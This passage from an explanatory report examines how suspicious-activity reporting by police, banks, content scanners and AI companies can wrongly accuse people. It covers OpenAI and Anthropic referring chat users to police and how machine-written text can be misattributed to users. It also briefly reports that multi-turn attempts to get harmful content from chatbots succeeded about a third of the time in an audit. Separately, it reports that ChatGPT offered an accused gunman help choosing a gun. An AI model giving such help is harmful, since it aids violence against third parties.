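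This lack of feedback hurts accuracy. An officer who reports a man for photographing an overpass will keep making such reports, and the analyst who approved the report will keep approving them, unless someone tells them the man was just a photographer. Interviews with participants can't reveal the problem, because people who never hear about their mistakes will sincerely say that things are going well.

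A year later GAO looked at how DHS grades the centers. GAO's *Information Sharing* reports that they averaged about 92 out of 100 in the 2013 assessment, and that all ten directors GAO contacted found the assessment useful. The score measured whether a center had policies and procedures in place for its main activities. It didn't measure any effect on security, and there is no sign that it measured whether reports were true, so a center could presumably score 92 even if most of the people in its reports were innocent.

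In *Homeland Security* (2023), GAO found that the DHS Office of Intelligence and Analysis, which supports fusion centers, had not done some of its own required audits, such as checks on who was using the systems that hold sensitive data. In July 2025, GAO reported that the office had consistently met only some of its oversight responsibilities, according to MeriTalk's *Watchdog Flags Shortfalls in DHS Intelligence Oversight*.

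Michael German, a former FBI agent now at the Brennan Center for Justice, thinks the volume of collection is itself the danger. He told PBS, in *Intelligence fusion centers under scrutiny, accused of undermining civil rights*, that so much is collected that it becomes hard to tell which threats are real, and that constant alarms dull the response. German has campaigned against the centers' abuses, so his assessment isn't neutral, but it matches Waxman's complaint about a clogged system.

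An audit planned in California is much more relevant to false accusations. The California State Auditor's *California Fusion Centers* covers the State Threat Assessment Center and two local centers. The auditor intends to determine, as far as possible, whether the centers set and enforce data quality standards, and whether the way they choose what to share protects against spreading incorrect or misleading information. The auditor will also evaluate what the centers do when they discover they have already shared such information. The scope includes private contractors' data and analytical tools, and ten years of internal performance reviews. So far the auditor has published only the scope and no findings.

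When a police force deletes a false report from its own files, other agencies may still hold copies. Part 23 requires agencies to pass on corrections, but that duty doesn't extend to police SARs, so any similar duty for them depends on the SAR system's own protocols.

### Bank reports

Bank SARs are far more numerous. FinCEN, the Treasury bureau that collects them, counted about 4.6 million SARs in fiscal year 2023, or roughly 12,600 a day, including those from casinos, money transmitters and other financial firms.

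Firms have good reasons to file too many suspicious activity reports, a practice bankers call defensive filing. A bank that misses a money launderer can face heavy penalties. In October 2024 TD Bank pleaded guilty to US charges over its failure to control money laundering and agreed to pay about $3 billion. Reporting an innocent customer carries very little risk, because federal law protects the bank from lawsuits over the report and the customer usually never finds out.

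*A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (2011), by the economist Előd Takáts, models how fines for failing to report crimes can make banks' reports less informative. The bank can see how suspicious a payment looks, but the government sees only whether the bank reported it and, sometimes, whether it later turned out to be criminal. The government can therefore fine the bank for failing to report a crime, but has no easy way to punish a needless report. As the fine rises, the bank reports payments that it finds less and less suspicious. In the extreme case, the bank reports everything, and the government learns no more than if the bank had reported nothing. Takáts suggested lowering fines and charging banks a fee for each report.

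How much use do investigators make of the reports? The estimates are wildly different, partly because they measure different things.

| Who made the estimate | What they counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Bank Policy Institute, a lobby group for large banks (2018) | Share of bank SARs that led law enforcement to contact the bank | Median of 4% |
| GAO (2020) | Share of staff at six federal law enforcement agencies who used bank reports in investigations, 2015 to 2018 | More than 72% |
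| Criminal investigators at the Internal Revenue Service, the US tax agency (2025) | Share of cases recommended for prosecution in which the main subject had a related bank report | About 87% |

The banks' figure probably understates use, since an investigator can read a report in FinCEN's database without calling the bank. It also comes from an industry that wants to file fewer reports. The other two figures don't measure how many reports are useful. If almost every investigator searches the database and each finds a handful of helpful reports, millions of others could still be worthless. Both figures also count other reports that firms file under the same law, such as the routine ones on cash transactions over $10,000. Many people who run cash businesses will have one of those on file whether or not they are criminals.

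None of the estimates measures precision, but the Bank Policy Institute's survey gives a rough idea of how many alerts are filtered out before a report is filed. Its 19 banks reviewed about 16 million alerts in 2017 and filed some 640,000 bank SARs, so about 4% of the alerts survived human review. At the median follow-up rate of 4%, around 26,000 of the original alerts, or one in 600, would have led to a call from an investigator. That figure is rough because it treats a median as an average, and a call from an investigator doesn't establish guilt.

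GAO concluded in 2019 that banks did not regularly receive feedback on whether their reports were useful. Police officers made the same complaint about the FBI, and the lack of feedback does the same harm in both cases. A bank can't adjust its software to raise fewer false alarms if it never learns which alarms were false.

Regulators have begun to ease the pressure to file. In October 2025 FinCEN and the federal banking agencies issued guidance that a firm need not file a suspicious activity report just because a customer's transactions come close to the $10,000 level that triggers a cash report. A firm also doesn't have to conduct a separate review after filing to see whether the suspicious activity has continued, or record its reasons each time it decides not to file. The guidance clarified existing law without changing it. The point about repeat reviews may be the most valuable for people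 who are wrongly suspected, because five reports on one customer look like five pieces of evidence even when the last four exist only because of the first.

### What this means for machine-written text

The audits concern reports that officers and bank staff wrote about people who photographed bridges, gave talks at mosques or moved money in odd ways. What follows about machine-written text is therefore inference, though the path such text would take through the same systems is fairly easy to trace.

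If the company that holds the playwright's notes sent his monologue to a fusion center, it would easily meet the looser standard, which doesn't require the analyst to establish a definable crime. The monologue names a building and a night, so it looks much more like planning than a question about a bus's fuel tank does. The analyst might call the playwright, learn about the play and close the matter, as a reviewer at DHS might have done. But an analyst with forty other reports to read that day might not have time to call.

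Next, nobody would correct the mistake. The employee who sent the monologue would hear nothing back and send the next one. Machine-written text makes this problem worse than in the older cases, because the playwright doesn't know there is anything to explain, while the photographer in Galt could explain himself to the officer in front of him.

The report would then stay on file. The people who sued over police SARs alleged that the FBI keeps the reports for 30 years in eGuardian, its national database for them, even after deciding that they have no link to terrorism. Seeborg pointed out that, according to the plaintiffs' filings, unvalidated reports don't become available for general sharing, and that the protocols include some measures for removing unfounded information. Keeping the report for even a much shorter time would be a problem, because the best evidence in the playwright's favor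 is the chat in which he asked for a villain's speech, and he or the chatbot company may delete it within months. An analyst who found the report ten years later would see the threat but have no way to find out where it came from.

Finally, one false report could seem to confirm another. If the bank of the farmer whose AI agent ordered sacks of stump remover had reported the purchase, and a scanner had flagged a paragraph in his notes, an analyst would see two independent sources, each making the other more believable. Software would have placed the order and written the paragraph, but neither the bank nor the scanning company would have any reason to suspect this.

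Federal guidance has started to address part of this. The Joint Counterterrorism Assessment Team's *Violent Extremists' Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2024) advises public safety officials to corroborate content and determine its source, its reliability and the intent of the person who posted it. An official who followed that advice carefully would clear the playwright. But the guidance was written to help officials spot how extremists might use AI. For text, it recommends checking whether a message comes from a known number or account and whether it sounds like something the sender would say. A monologue in a notes app has no sender, and it comes from the account one would expect. After those checks, the guidance recommends reporting suspicious activity through fusion centers and eGuardian.

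## What have audits of message and file scanning found?

Most police reports begin when an officer or passer-by notices something. Content scanning reaches far more people because one company's software can check billions of files in a year. The published evidence mostly concerns images of child abuse, so it applies only by analogy to machine-written text. Software that reads pupils' schoolwork is a much closer comparison.

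### Right about the file, wrong about the person

A hash match is strong evidence about a file, but it doesn't show how the file got onto someone's phone. The German government's *Sexualdelikte gegen Kinder* (2025), an answer to questions in parliament, gives two examples. In one, a phone automatically saves an illegal image posted in a group chat. In the other, parents find such an image on their child's phone and forward it to other parents or the school as a warning. In both cases, a scanner could correctly flag the image even though the phone's owner isn't an abuser.

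A 2021 reform of German law made even such cases serious crimes, according to heise online's *Sexual abuse*, and parliament reversed it in 2024. Prosecutors can now drop a case if the person's guilt is slight and a trial would serve no public interest, though possession is still an offense even for a worried parent. The government does not know how often prosecutors do this, because the national statistics don't generally sort closed cases by offense.

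In 2025 German police recorded 34,819 suspects over images of child abuse, and 15,161 of them (44%) were children or adolescents, according to the federal abuse commissioner's *Sexualisierte Gewalt gegen Kinder und Jugendliche* (2026). Often they had filmed themselves or forwarded an image to friends without thinking. Some of that is a real offense, but it is misleading to describe a 13-year-old who passed on a picture as a "suspect in a child abuse case".

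Where police find a link can also mislead them. In 2025 Germany's Federal Criminal Police Office (BKA) told the hosting company Flokinet that two addresses on its servers held criminal material, and urged it to remove them. Meister (2026) reports in *BKA meldet Kinderpornografie, die keine ist* that one address led to a video of the film composer Hans Zimmer at work and the other to a song by a Spanish opera singer. Both videos were on YouTube. Flokinet's server had only offered another way to watch them, and the server had been offline for six months.

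Flokinet pointed this out within two hours and got no reply. Nobody at the BKA seems to have opened the links before calling them evidence of a crime. When the journalist sent questions, the BKA's press office explained that it automatically collects links from criminal platforms and asks providers to delete the linked content, and that a few links may lead to lawful pages. The BKA withdrew the notice the next day.

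A classifier can also be wrong about the file. In February 2021 a father in San Francisco photographed his young son's swollen genitals because a nurse wanted to see them before a video appointment. His phone copied the pictures to Google, whose classifier flagged them, and two days later Google closed his account. Google also reported him, and the police got warrants for his searches, location history, messages and photos. The investigator concluded that no crime had occurred but couldn't reach him to tell him, because Google had cut off his email and phone number. Google still refused to restore the account, saying that its reviewers had not seen a rash or redness in the pictures. Kashmir Hill reported the case in the New York Times in August 2022.

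The case is nearly six years old, and Google's software has presumably changed since. But the reviewers had only the photographs, without the nurse's request that would have explained them, much as the employee who read the playwright's monologue had only four sentences. A scanner that looks for threats in prose can misjudge the words, and even when it judges them correctly, they don't reveal who wrote them or why.

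### Searching for something rare

Illegal files make up a tiny share of what companies scan. The European Commission's *Durchführung der Verordnung (EU) 2021/1232* (2025), a report on voluntary scanning in the EU, includes figures from two companies that disclosed both the amounts they scanned and found. In 2023, LinkedIn scanned more than 24 million images and a million videos from the EU and identified two illegal images. Microsoft scanned more than 11.7 billion items worldwide and identified about 32,000, or roughly one in 366,000.

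As an illustration, if both companies used software that wrongly flagged one harmless file in a million, Microsoft would get about 11,700 false alarms alongside its 32,000 real finds, so 73% of its flags would be right. LinkedIn would get 25 false alarms alongside its two real finds, so only 7% of its flags would be right. The gap would come entirely from the difference in base rates. The companies' totals can't be used to work out their real error rates, and they include only what the companies found.

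Hash matching also covers only part of the work. Yubo, a social app, blocked 7,720 accounts in the EU in 2023. Two had spread known images, 938 had spread new ones, and 6,780 had solicited or sexually exploited a child. Hash matching can account for only the two accounts that spread known images. The rest depended on a person or program judging a new image or someone's behavior, where mistakes are more likely.

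The Commission warns against drawing strong conclusions from comparisons between companies. None of the companies used the standard reporting form, which appeared only toward the end of the period, and many member states sent late or incomplete data.

Companies also flag people on much weaker grounds when the consequences are mild. In a letter to Senator Chuck Grassley, Meta (2026) wrote that in 2025 it identified more than 265 million Facebook accounts and 135 million Instagram accounts with "potentially suspicious behavior". The signals include a teenager blocking an adult or someone repeatedly searching for certain terms. Meta then limited those accounts' contact with teenagers.

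Few of those 400 million accounts can belong to predators. Meta's threshold may well be sensible when the only result is that a stranger can't message a teenager, but the same list would do great harm in a police database. Anyone who passes on a flag should therefore explain what it was for, not just report that a company's system "flagged" someone.

### Germany's 99,375 irrelevant reports

US companies send reports to NCMEC, which passes those that concern Germany to the BKA. In 2024, the BKA received 205,728 reports and found 106,353 of them relevant under German criminal law, according to the German interior ministry's *Sexueller Missbrauch von Kindern* (2025). The other 99,375, or 48%, were not relevant.

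Critics call the 48% false reports. Donata Vogtschmidt, a member of parliament for the Left party, used the term in June 2026 and added that these reports intrude on the intimate lives of minors in particular. Officials emphasize the other half and treat every report as a lead, which BKA staff check for grounds to start an investigation. By that measure the system is improving, since relevant reports rose by 19% from 89,336 in 2023. The BDK, a detectives' union, wants the law to guarantee hash matching as a minimum.

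The BKA's count doesn't quite support either side's reading. A report can fall outside German criminal law even when the scanner worked as intended. US companies apply US law and their own rules, which differ from German law, and US law requires NCMEC to forward the reports to foreign police. Meta's letter gives other examples of reports that may not lead to a case, such as a viral meme shared by thousands of people or a picture of gore that had nothing to do with children. Some of these are scanner errors and some aren't. The ministry did not say how many of the 99,375 reports were scanner errors, so the 48% figure can't be treated as the software's error rate.

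The 99,375 rejected reports are not a count of people accused. BKA staff sort the reports before sending cases to the police forces of the 16 states, so most people behind the rejected ones probably never hear of them. They may still have lost an account, and strangers may have looked at their private pictures. The 106,353 figure also overstates the number of offenders, because it can include cases where a phone saved an illegal image by itself or a parent passed one on to warn the school.

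Holger Münch, the BKA's president, said the BKA forwarded 16,000 cases from the 2024 reports to state authorities, according to heise online. That is 8% of the 205,728 reports received, though one case can presumably combine many reports about the same person. Münch also said that 75% of leads result in an identified suspect. If he meant 75% of the relevant reports, that would be nearly 80,000 reports, five times the number of forwarded cases, which is possible only if many reports were combined into each case. The 75% is probably a share of some smaller group, so it shouldn't be read as a success rate for all 205,728 reports.

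A count of how the cases ended would make the argument much easier to settle. In September 2026, in *Effiziente Strafverfolgung im digitalen Raum*, Rupp, Jünger and colleagues asked the government on behalf of the right-wing AfD party how many of the 106,353 reports had led to an investigation, a search, or a charge or conviction. The government may be unable to answer the last part, given what it said a year earlier about its court statistics.

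People who report things online are not obviously more accurate than software. Austria's hotline for illegal online material has handled 392,696 reports in 27 years, and on average only 25% concerned illegal material, according to Stopline's *Jahresbericht 2025*. The figure for NCMEC is 52%. But this comparison makes scanning look better than it should, because it leaves out the consequences of a wrong report. A member of the public usually reports a web page, and a mistake wastes a few minutes of a hotline worker's time, whereas a company's report can point to a customer.

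Germany's own hotlines check each report for criminal relevance before passing it to the BKA. The hotlines and the BKA together logged 49,231 reports in 2025, up from 31,536, according to the German parliament's *49.231 Hinweise auf kinderpornografische Inhalte in 2025* (2026). So a national system can check reports before they reach the police, at least at a quarter of the volume that NCMEC sends.

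### The months without an EU permission

EU privacy law forbids companies to monitor people's messages without their consent. From 2021, a temporary exception let them scan voluntarily for child abuse material. The European Parliament voted against another extension in March 2026, and the exception lapsed on April 3. EU governments brought it back on July 23, according to *EU temporarily extends controversial chat-scanning regime until 2028* (Euronews, 2026). Scanning remains voluntary under the new exception, which runs until April 2028 and does not cover apps with end-to-end encryption, such as WhatsApp and Signal. The exception applies to messages between people but not to chatbot conversations, which AI companies scan under their own policies.

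Reports did not fall drastically after the exception lapsed, although the BKA had warned that they would, and the concrete gap that the BDK had spoken of did not appear on any scale. In late June, Meister (2026) published monthly figures from the interior ministry and the BKA in *Weiterhin massenhaft Hinweise auf Kindesmissbrauch*. NCMEC was still sending more than 500 reports a day, against an average of about 560 in 2024, and roughly half were still irrelevant under criminal law. The BKA said that the numbers often vary a good deal and that it could not link the slight dip to the lapse. A decline had begun earlier in at least one state, Lower Saxony, where NCMEC cases fell by 6.5% in 2025, according to its interior ministry's *Cybercrime und Kinderpornografie in Niedersachsen 2025*.

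The figures are not enough to support Meister's conclusion that the EU law isn't needed. Google, Meta, Microsoft and Snap had announced that they would keep scanning and rely on other EU rules or on their terms of service. The gap is therefore weak evidence of what would happen if scanning stopped, and no evidence of whether a court would have accepted those other grounds. It does suggest that changing the legal permission alone will barely affect how many people the software flags.

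### Meta's "junk" tips

In February 2026, US child abuse investigators testified that Meta's AI moderation was producing "junk" tips. NCMEC criticized the company's reporting in a letter the following month. Meta's fullest reply is its letter to Grassley, dated May 19. In it, the company says it has made more than 100 technical improvements since May 2024 and disputes NCMEC's account of its work, but also concedes quite a lot.

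When Meta expanded its scanning of Instagram in mid-2025, it sent NCMEC and the police large numbers of duplicate and near-duplicate reports. In October 2025 NCMEC pointed out that some reports contained gore with no connection to children, which Meta traced to how its system bundled files. Meta says it has fixed both problems. Duplicate reports don't add new suspects, but they can make one weak suspicion look like several, as repeat bank reports on the same customer can.

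Meta's age classifier is the more troubling case. It estimates users' ages from their profiles, activity and contacts, and Meta reports some conversations as child exploitation because it classifies one party as a minor, even though that person's account gives an adult age. Police complained that the reports did not explain why Meta believed the person was a minor, and that they could not get a judge's permission to request records on that basis. The estimate of one person's age is then the only ground for suspecting the other, so if it is wrong, Meta has reported an adult for child exploitation over a private conversation with another adult.

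Meta responded by explaining the technology in its reports and by including at least 30 messages from any text conversation, so that investigators can see whether anyone admits to being younger. Since December 2025 it has also labeled reports that rest only on the classifier's estimate, with no admission in the messages or the profile, though it still sends them. Both changes would help against false attribution more generally. Thirty messages would be enough to show that two people were writing a story together, and readers could see from the label which parts of a report are a machine's inference.

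The wider US reporting duty accounts for part of the large volume of reports. US law doesn't require companies to search for abuse, but it does require them to report what they become aware of, and they face fines if they knowingly fail to. The REPORT Act of 2024 extended the duty from abuse images to the enticement and sex trafficking of children. The risk of fines gives companies the same incentive to over-report that Takáts described for banks.

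Meta's reports of online enticement surged from 2024, and investigators struggled to sort them. In September 2025 Meta and NCMEC introduced a category for sexual conversations without aggravating factors, which NCMEC was meant to pass on for information only. According to Meta, a coding error at NCMEC sent these reports to investigators anyway until January 2026. Correcting the error cut the volume of reports that investigators received about anything other than abuse images by about 45%.

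If Meta's account is accurate, a good part of the junk came from a routing mistake, and the investigators who blamed Meta's AI were partly wrong. The account deserves some caution because Meta is attributing the error to somebody else. It also doesn't rule out problems with the classifier, because Meta considered the misrouted reports low priority and sent them anyway.

In the last quarter of 2025, Meta sent more than 2.6 million reports. Over 660,000 of them concerned inappropriate interactions with children, and these must often have been based on written messages. Nothing in Meta's letter suggests that anyone checks whether a person typed those messages.

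### Monitoring what pupils write

Many US schools run software that scans whatever pupils type in their school accounts, including essays, chats and emails, and alerts staff to signs of violence or self-harm. In 2025 the Associated Press published an investigation of the results, based on records it had requested from school districts and focused on Gaggle, one of the main vendors.

In Lawrence, Kansas, Gaggle flagged more than 1,200 incidents over ten months. School officials judged almost two-thirds of them to be false alarms, including more than 200 from homework, even though Gaggle's staff review flagged material before the company alerts a school. Pupils in a photography class had to explain themselves because the software flagged their pictures as containing nudity. Officials later adjusted the software's settings.

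Polk County, Florida, received nearly 500 alerts over four years, and 72 cases ended with a pupil in involuntary psychiatric care under state law. This figure is harder to interpret than the one from Lawrence because a hospital stay might mean that the software had found a child in danger or that adults overreacted to a sentence. Defenders of the software can fairly point out that one prevented suicide outweighs many awkward conversations in the principal's office. Nobody has counted the children in danger whom the software missed.

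The most serious false alarm was in Tennessee in 2023. Classmates had been teasing a 13-year-old girl about her tan, and she replied in a school chat with a joke about killing people of the nationality they had called her. Gaggle flagged it, and police arrested her that morning. She was strip-searched and spent the night in a cell, and a court later ordered eight weeks of house arrest. State law requires schools to report threats of mass violence to the police immediately, which left little time to read the rest of the chat first. Gaggle's chief executive said the school had not used the product as intended, and that he wished the school had treated the episode as a teachable moment.

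The girl typed the words herself, and none of the pupils in the investigation got into trouble over text written by a chatbot. The danger is easiest to see in homework. Suppose a boy asks a chatbot for a short story about a bullied pupil who takes a knife to school, then pastes it into a document in his school account. The software would detect a first-person plan that mentions a weapon and a place, and the document's history would show that he put it there.

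The student has probably broken a rule about using AI for homework, so he has a reason to claim that he wrote the story himself. If the alert reaches his English teacher, who set the assignment, the teacher should be able to clear it up in a minute. If it reaches the police at eleven at night, nobody there will know about the assignment, and he may well lie when they first question him, which would make the text look more like his.

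## What happens when AI companies report their users to the police?

Every chat log that an AI company scans contains machine-written text, unlike pupils' homework, which may or may not. The user and the chatbot take turns, so the chatbot writes about half the messages, and usually more than half the words because its replies tend to be longer than the user's questions. If machine-written text is likely to cause false accusations anywhere, it is likely to do so in these scans.

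AI companies also have the best evidence for avoiding such a mistake, because their servers store each turn with a label showing who supplied it. A reviewer at OpenAI who opened the playwright's chat would see him ask for a villain's speech and ChatGPT write it, whereas the employee who reported him worked for a notes app and had only the speech. Mistakes about who wrote a text should therefore be rare inside an AI company and more likely when someone else receives only part of a log.

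### How a chat reaches the police

The fullest public description of the process is OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (April 2026). OpenAI first uses classifiers, hash matching and models that can reason about a text to look for signs of harm in what it calls "user content and behavior". It doesn't explain there whether ChatGPT's own replies count toward a flag, which would matter to anyone whose mild request got a lurid answer.

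Trained staff then read the flagged conversation with the surrounding exchanges and any pattern in the account over time. They can dismiss the case, ban the user or escalate it. Escalated cases get a longer investigation with structured criteria, and mental health and behavioral experts help with the difficult ones. OpenAI notifies the police when a conversation shows an "imminent and credible risk of harm to others". It does not report users who threaten only themselves, according to 虎嗅网's *第一个被AI 报警抓进去的人* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site.

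OpenAI has loosened its wording on when it reports users to the police. In August 2025, the company wrote that it "may refer" cases with an "imminent threat of serious physical harm to others" to law enforcement, as Al-Sibai reported in *People Are Furious That OpenAI Is Reporting ChatGPT Conversations to Law Enforcement*. By April 2026, it had changed "may refer" to "notify" and dropped "serious physical". OpenAI also now calls its criteria flexible, because a user may never mention the target, means and timing of an attack.

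Relaxing the criteria for reporting users to the police makes sense because real attackers can be vague. But a reviewer who looks for a target, a means and a date can find all three in a playwright's monologue, because convincing villains make specific threats. The change should catch more angry people, some of them dangerous, without helping reviewers tell them apart from people writing fiction.

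When police request a user's data, OpenAI's policy (OpenAI, 2026) requires a warrant or the equivalent before the company hands over the content of chats. The company also promises to tell the user first, except where the law forbids it or in exceptional cases. Neither safeguard applies when the company reports a user on its own initiative. US law lets companies volunteer user data in an emergency but sets no safety standard for them to follow, as 虎嗅网 notes, and OpenAI's promise of notice covers only government demands.

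Anthropic publishes less about how it decides whether to report users. According to TechSpot, it may share user information in limited emergencies if it believes this is necessary to prevent death or serious physical injury. Tech Jacks Solutions, which relies on other people's reviews of the policy, reports that privacy terms in force since July 8, 2026 let Anthropic share this information on its own "good faith belief", without a subpoena or court order. In *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can*, Brinsa (2026) complains that the policies cover what Anthropic may do but not who decides, how fast, or against what threshold.

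| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Stated test for telling the police | "Imminent and credible" risk of harm to others | Disclosure necessary to prevent death or serious injury |
| Detailed criteria | Not public | Not public |
| Referrals over violence | More than 200, July to September 2026 | No count |
| How many proved mistaken | Not public | Not public |

OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in the third quarter of 2026, or a little over two a day. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that the company gave no baseline, so outsiders can't tell whether the number is rising or what share of flagged chats it represents. The first Community Safety Report is due in early 2027.

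In the first half of 2026, according to OpenAI, governments sent it 146 requests for the content of users' accounts and 28 emergency requests. The company made more referrals of its own in the next three months than both combined. The figures aren't directly comparable, because one request can cover several accounts and a referral may include only part of a chat. Even so, more chat-based leads now seem to come from OpenAI than from the police.

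Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) lists 11.4 million banned accounts from January to June, 398,000 appeals and 42,000 reversals. About 11% of appeals succeeded, but that isn't an error rate for violent threats, because the bans cover every kind of violation, including use from countries that Anthropic doesn't serve. Banned users find out and can appeal, but a user whom the company reports to the police may not learn of it until officers arrive.

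### Tumbler Ridge

In June 2025, OpenAI's software flagged an account for possible violence, and the company banned it without telling the police. Eight months later, according to Canadian police, the 18-year-old account holder killed eight people and injured about 25 in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then killed herself. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) describes these events.

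OpenAI said the account had not shown "credible and imminent planning", so it fell below the threshold for a referral. After the ban, she opened a second account and kept talking to ChatGPT until shortly before the attack, according to Security Management's *For Violent Attackers, AI Chatbots Prove Dangerously Helpful*. Because of the ban, OpenAI could no longer monitor her through the account it knew to be worrying.

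Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, later wrote to the town that he was "deeply sorry" the company had not reported the shooter. OraCore's *Why OpenAI Must Stop Treating Violent Threats as a Threshold Test* treats the apology as proof that the standard was wrong. It may have been, but news reports differ on what OpenAI's staff had seen. TechSpot describes conversations about gun violence, while Wilkins (2026), in *Anthropic Reports User to the Police*, writes that the shooter relied heavily on ChatGPT to plan the attack and that staff knew of those chats months beforehand. To judge the reviewers fairly, we would need to see the messages themselves and the similar chats from that month that led to nothing.

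OpenAI promised the Canadian government that it would get better at spotting banned users who return and would prioritize the highest-risk offenders. The flexible criteria appeared in its April statement. In October it announced limits on what ChatGPT will discuss about past mass attacks, whatever the user's age or reason for asking. According to Bot Mutiny, ChatGPT will also answer more cautiously after recent warning signs of violence and may end chats that fixate on hurting someone.

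Canada's government introduced an online-harms bill, C-34, in June 2026. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Online Harms AI Audit* tested four chatbots against the harms the bill addresses, and about one in three multi-turn attempts to elicit harmful content succeeded. British Columbia sued OpenAI and Altman, arguing that the company could have prevented the shooting. Florida sued over a different attack, the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, and its attorney general opened a criminal investigation. In subpoenas, the state asked OpenAI how it responds when users threaten to harm others, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

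These actions all concern harm that a company allegedly failed to prevent or helped cause, not needless reports. Banks came to over-report under much the same pressure.

### The referrals known in detail

Journalists have published enough about six referrals, all from 2026, to show what the user wrote. OpenAI made one of them, about the Florida man who threatened to kill his former girlfriend, and Anthropic made the other five.

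The San Francisco Focal's *Anthropic Reported Users to SFPD for Threats Made in Claude Chats* (2026) relays the San Francisco Standard's reporting on police records. Anthropic filed at least nine police reports in San Francisco this year about threats to its staff and offices, and five of them came from chats with Claude or with customer support. The company gave officers identifying details in all five, even when its own security staff doubted the threat.

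In June a user in Oklahoma, angry about a refund and unable to reach a human, wrote in a support chat that he would come to the office with his pistol. An Anthropic security employee found that the man had a record of violence and considered the threat credible, while noting that the company has no office in Oklahoma. The man later said that Anthropic had been right to report him, and he still uses Claude.

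In July a user wrote that they would bomb the San Francisco headquarters that afternoon. Anthropic reported the threat the next day. The analyst who spoke to officers did not consider it credible because no attack had happened.

In August a user claimed to have bought a rifle and to have Anthropic's chief executive in his sights. The employee who dealt with the police said he wasn't worried for his own safety but wanted the incident on record. The user said he had been joking. Anthropic banned his account, and a spokesperson called the episode "our safeguards process working as intended", according to Brinsa. Another user, whose threat Anthropic's security staff believed, said he was not banned.

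The fifth case is a Florida woman who used Claude as a diary. At 5:10 one Saturday morning in September, she told Claude that she would shoot up the sheriff's office, and the following night she wrote that she had a new gun. Automated monitoring flagged the messages, a review team read them, and Anthropic told the police. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘You are never truly anonymous’* that deputies arrested her at home. She faces a second-degree felony charge, and news reports have not yet given an outcome. Florida's law covers threats that another person may view, so a court may have to decide whether it applies to a diary kept in a chatbot.

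In the latest case, a South Korean man in his forties told Claude on November 24 that he would blow up Anthropic's headquarters and send explosives by courier. Anthropic gave the chat and his user details to the FBI, which passed them to the Korean police, who traced him through his IP address. Officers went to his home near Seoul on December 2 with a special unit standing by, according to 凤凰网's *韩国男子与Claude聊天扬言炸Anthropic公司，惊动FBI* (2026). They found nothing dangerous. He said he had disliked one of Claude's answers and made a joke in anger, and the police did not open a formal case. New Vision called the visit a raid in its headline, *Police raid South Korean man's home over threat to Claude AI chatbot* (2026).

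In all six cases the company reported words that the user had typed, and no known referral rested on text that the AI had written. There is little dispute about authorship, because the Florida man pleaded guilty and four of the others admitted or explained their messages. If any of these people were wronged, it was because someone misread what they meant.

Six cases are a small sample, though. Four of them involve threats against Anthropic itself, largely because journalists searched police records in the city where it has its headquarters. OpenAI's only known case dates from May, before the quarter in which it made more than 200 referrals. An author error among those referrals could easily have stayed out of the news.

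The timing of the reports also fits poorly with the companies' stated reason for making them, which is that they believe a danger is imminent. Anthropic reported the July bomb threat after the afternoon in question had passed. It reported the August threat, made on a Friday, at nine o'clock the following Tuesday. The knock on the Korean man's door came eight days after his message. The FBI and the Korean police caused some of the delay, and a threat can remain real after its date has passed. But a company that discloses private chats for this reason should act faster.

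### Logs with one side missing

The log in the Florida stalking case contained only the man's messages, according to a Palm Beach Post report that Berrien quotes in *ChatGPT Reports Man To FBI After Disturbing Threats*. It is unclear whether OpenAI, the FBI or someone else left out ChatGPT's replies.

Removing the chatbot's replies from the log prevents anyone from mistaking its sentences for the suspect's. The remaining text shows that the words came through his account, but doesn't quite prove that he typed them. When OpenAI announced its policy in 2025, critics objected that anyone could pose as an enemy, threaten violence in a chat and wait for the police to visit the enemy, as Al-Sibai recounts. A user turn can also contain machine-written text. If the playwright pasted his monologue into a second chatbot and asked for comments, the villain's threat would appear there as a user turn.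 With the replies removed, that log would contain the threat, and perhaps the request for comments, but not the chat in which another program wrote it.

Logs that contain only the user's messages also leave out what the person was answering. For example, a woman might play an interactive crime story in which the chatbot narrates and she chooses each move. Her messages read "Wait behind his car", "Use the knife" and "Hide him in the boat shed". The narration makes clear that this is a game, but without it the log reads like a murder plan in her own words.

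The July bomb threat is a real example. It began "NO YOU CALL 911 AND TELL THEM" and included "I'M NOT IN CRISIS". Both phrases read like answers to a chatbot that has just recommended calling for help, and Claude did respond with a suicide helpline and the emergency number. Read alongside Claude's side of the conversation, the message looks more like it came from someone furious at scripted safety advice. That doesn't make the threat harmless, but an officer who had read both sides might well bring a different colleague to the door.

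Missing replies can also affect how deliberate a threat looks. The deputy in the stalking case thought the messages showed rehearsal and planning rather than vague outbursts. According to 虎嗅网, the man described waiting with flowers in the car park of her gym and what he would do if she refused him. But chatbots ask follow-up questions, and a person who answers them will give an increasingly detailed account. Both sides of the logs from the Florida State University shooting are public. In an exchange published by Orlando Weekly, ChatGPT asked the accused gunman, "Want to tell me more about what you're planning on using it for?" and offered to recommend a suitable gun or ammunition.

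Nobody knows whether ChatGPT drew out the stalker in this way. Even if it did, that would hardly change the verdict on him, since the woman's screenshots showed that he had threatened her directly. Without evidence like that, an officer would have only the details in the chat, some of which the user might have added in response to the chatbot's prompts.

AI companies have their own interest in what happens to their chatbots' replies. In the university case, the gunman's question about the gun's safety catch was one any new owner might ask, and ChatGPT gave a detailed answer three minutes before the shooting. ChatGPT's answers were still secret when eWEEK published *Florida AG’s OpenAI Probe Expands Beyond FSU Shooting Claims*. *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT*, from the Florida Attorney General's Office, reports that prosecutors then read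 the chats between the gunman and ChatGPT, and the state opened its criminal investigation of OpenAI. Because replies that could clear a user might also embarrass the company that holds them, police have good reason to ask for both sides of the conversation every time, regardless of who removed the replies in the stalking case.

### Should the threshold be lower or higher?

People who want companies to report more cite Tumbler Ridge first, and it is their best evidence. A reviewer saw something bad enough to ban the account, and eight people later died. Calling the police would have been a very small burden by comparison. Some OpenAI employees have raised alarms inside the company about failures to alert the police, according to a report that AI Law Wiki (2026) relays from unnamed sources.

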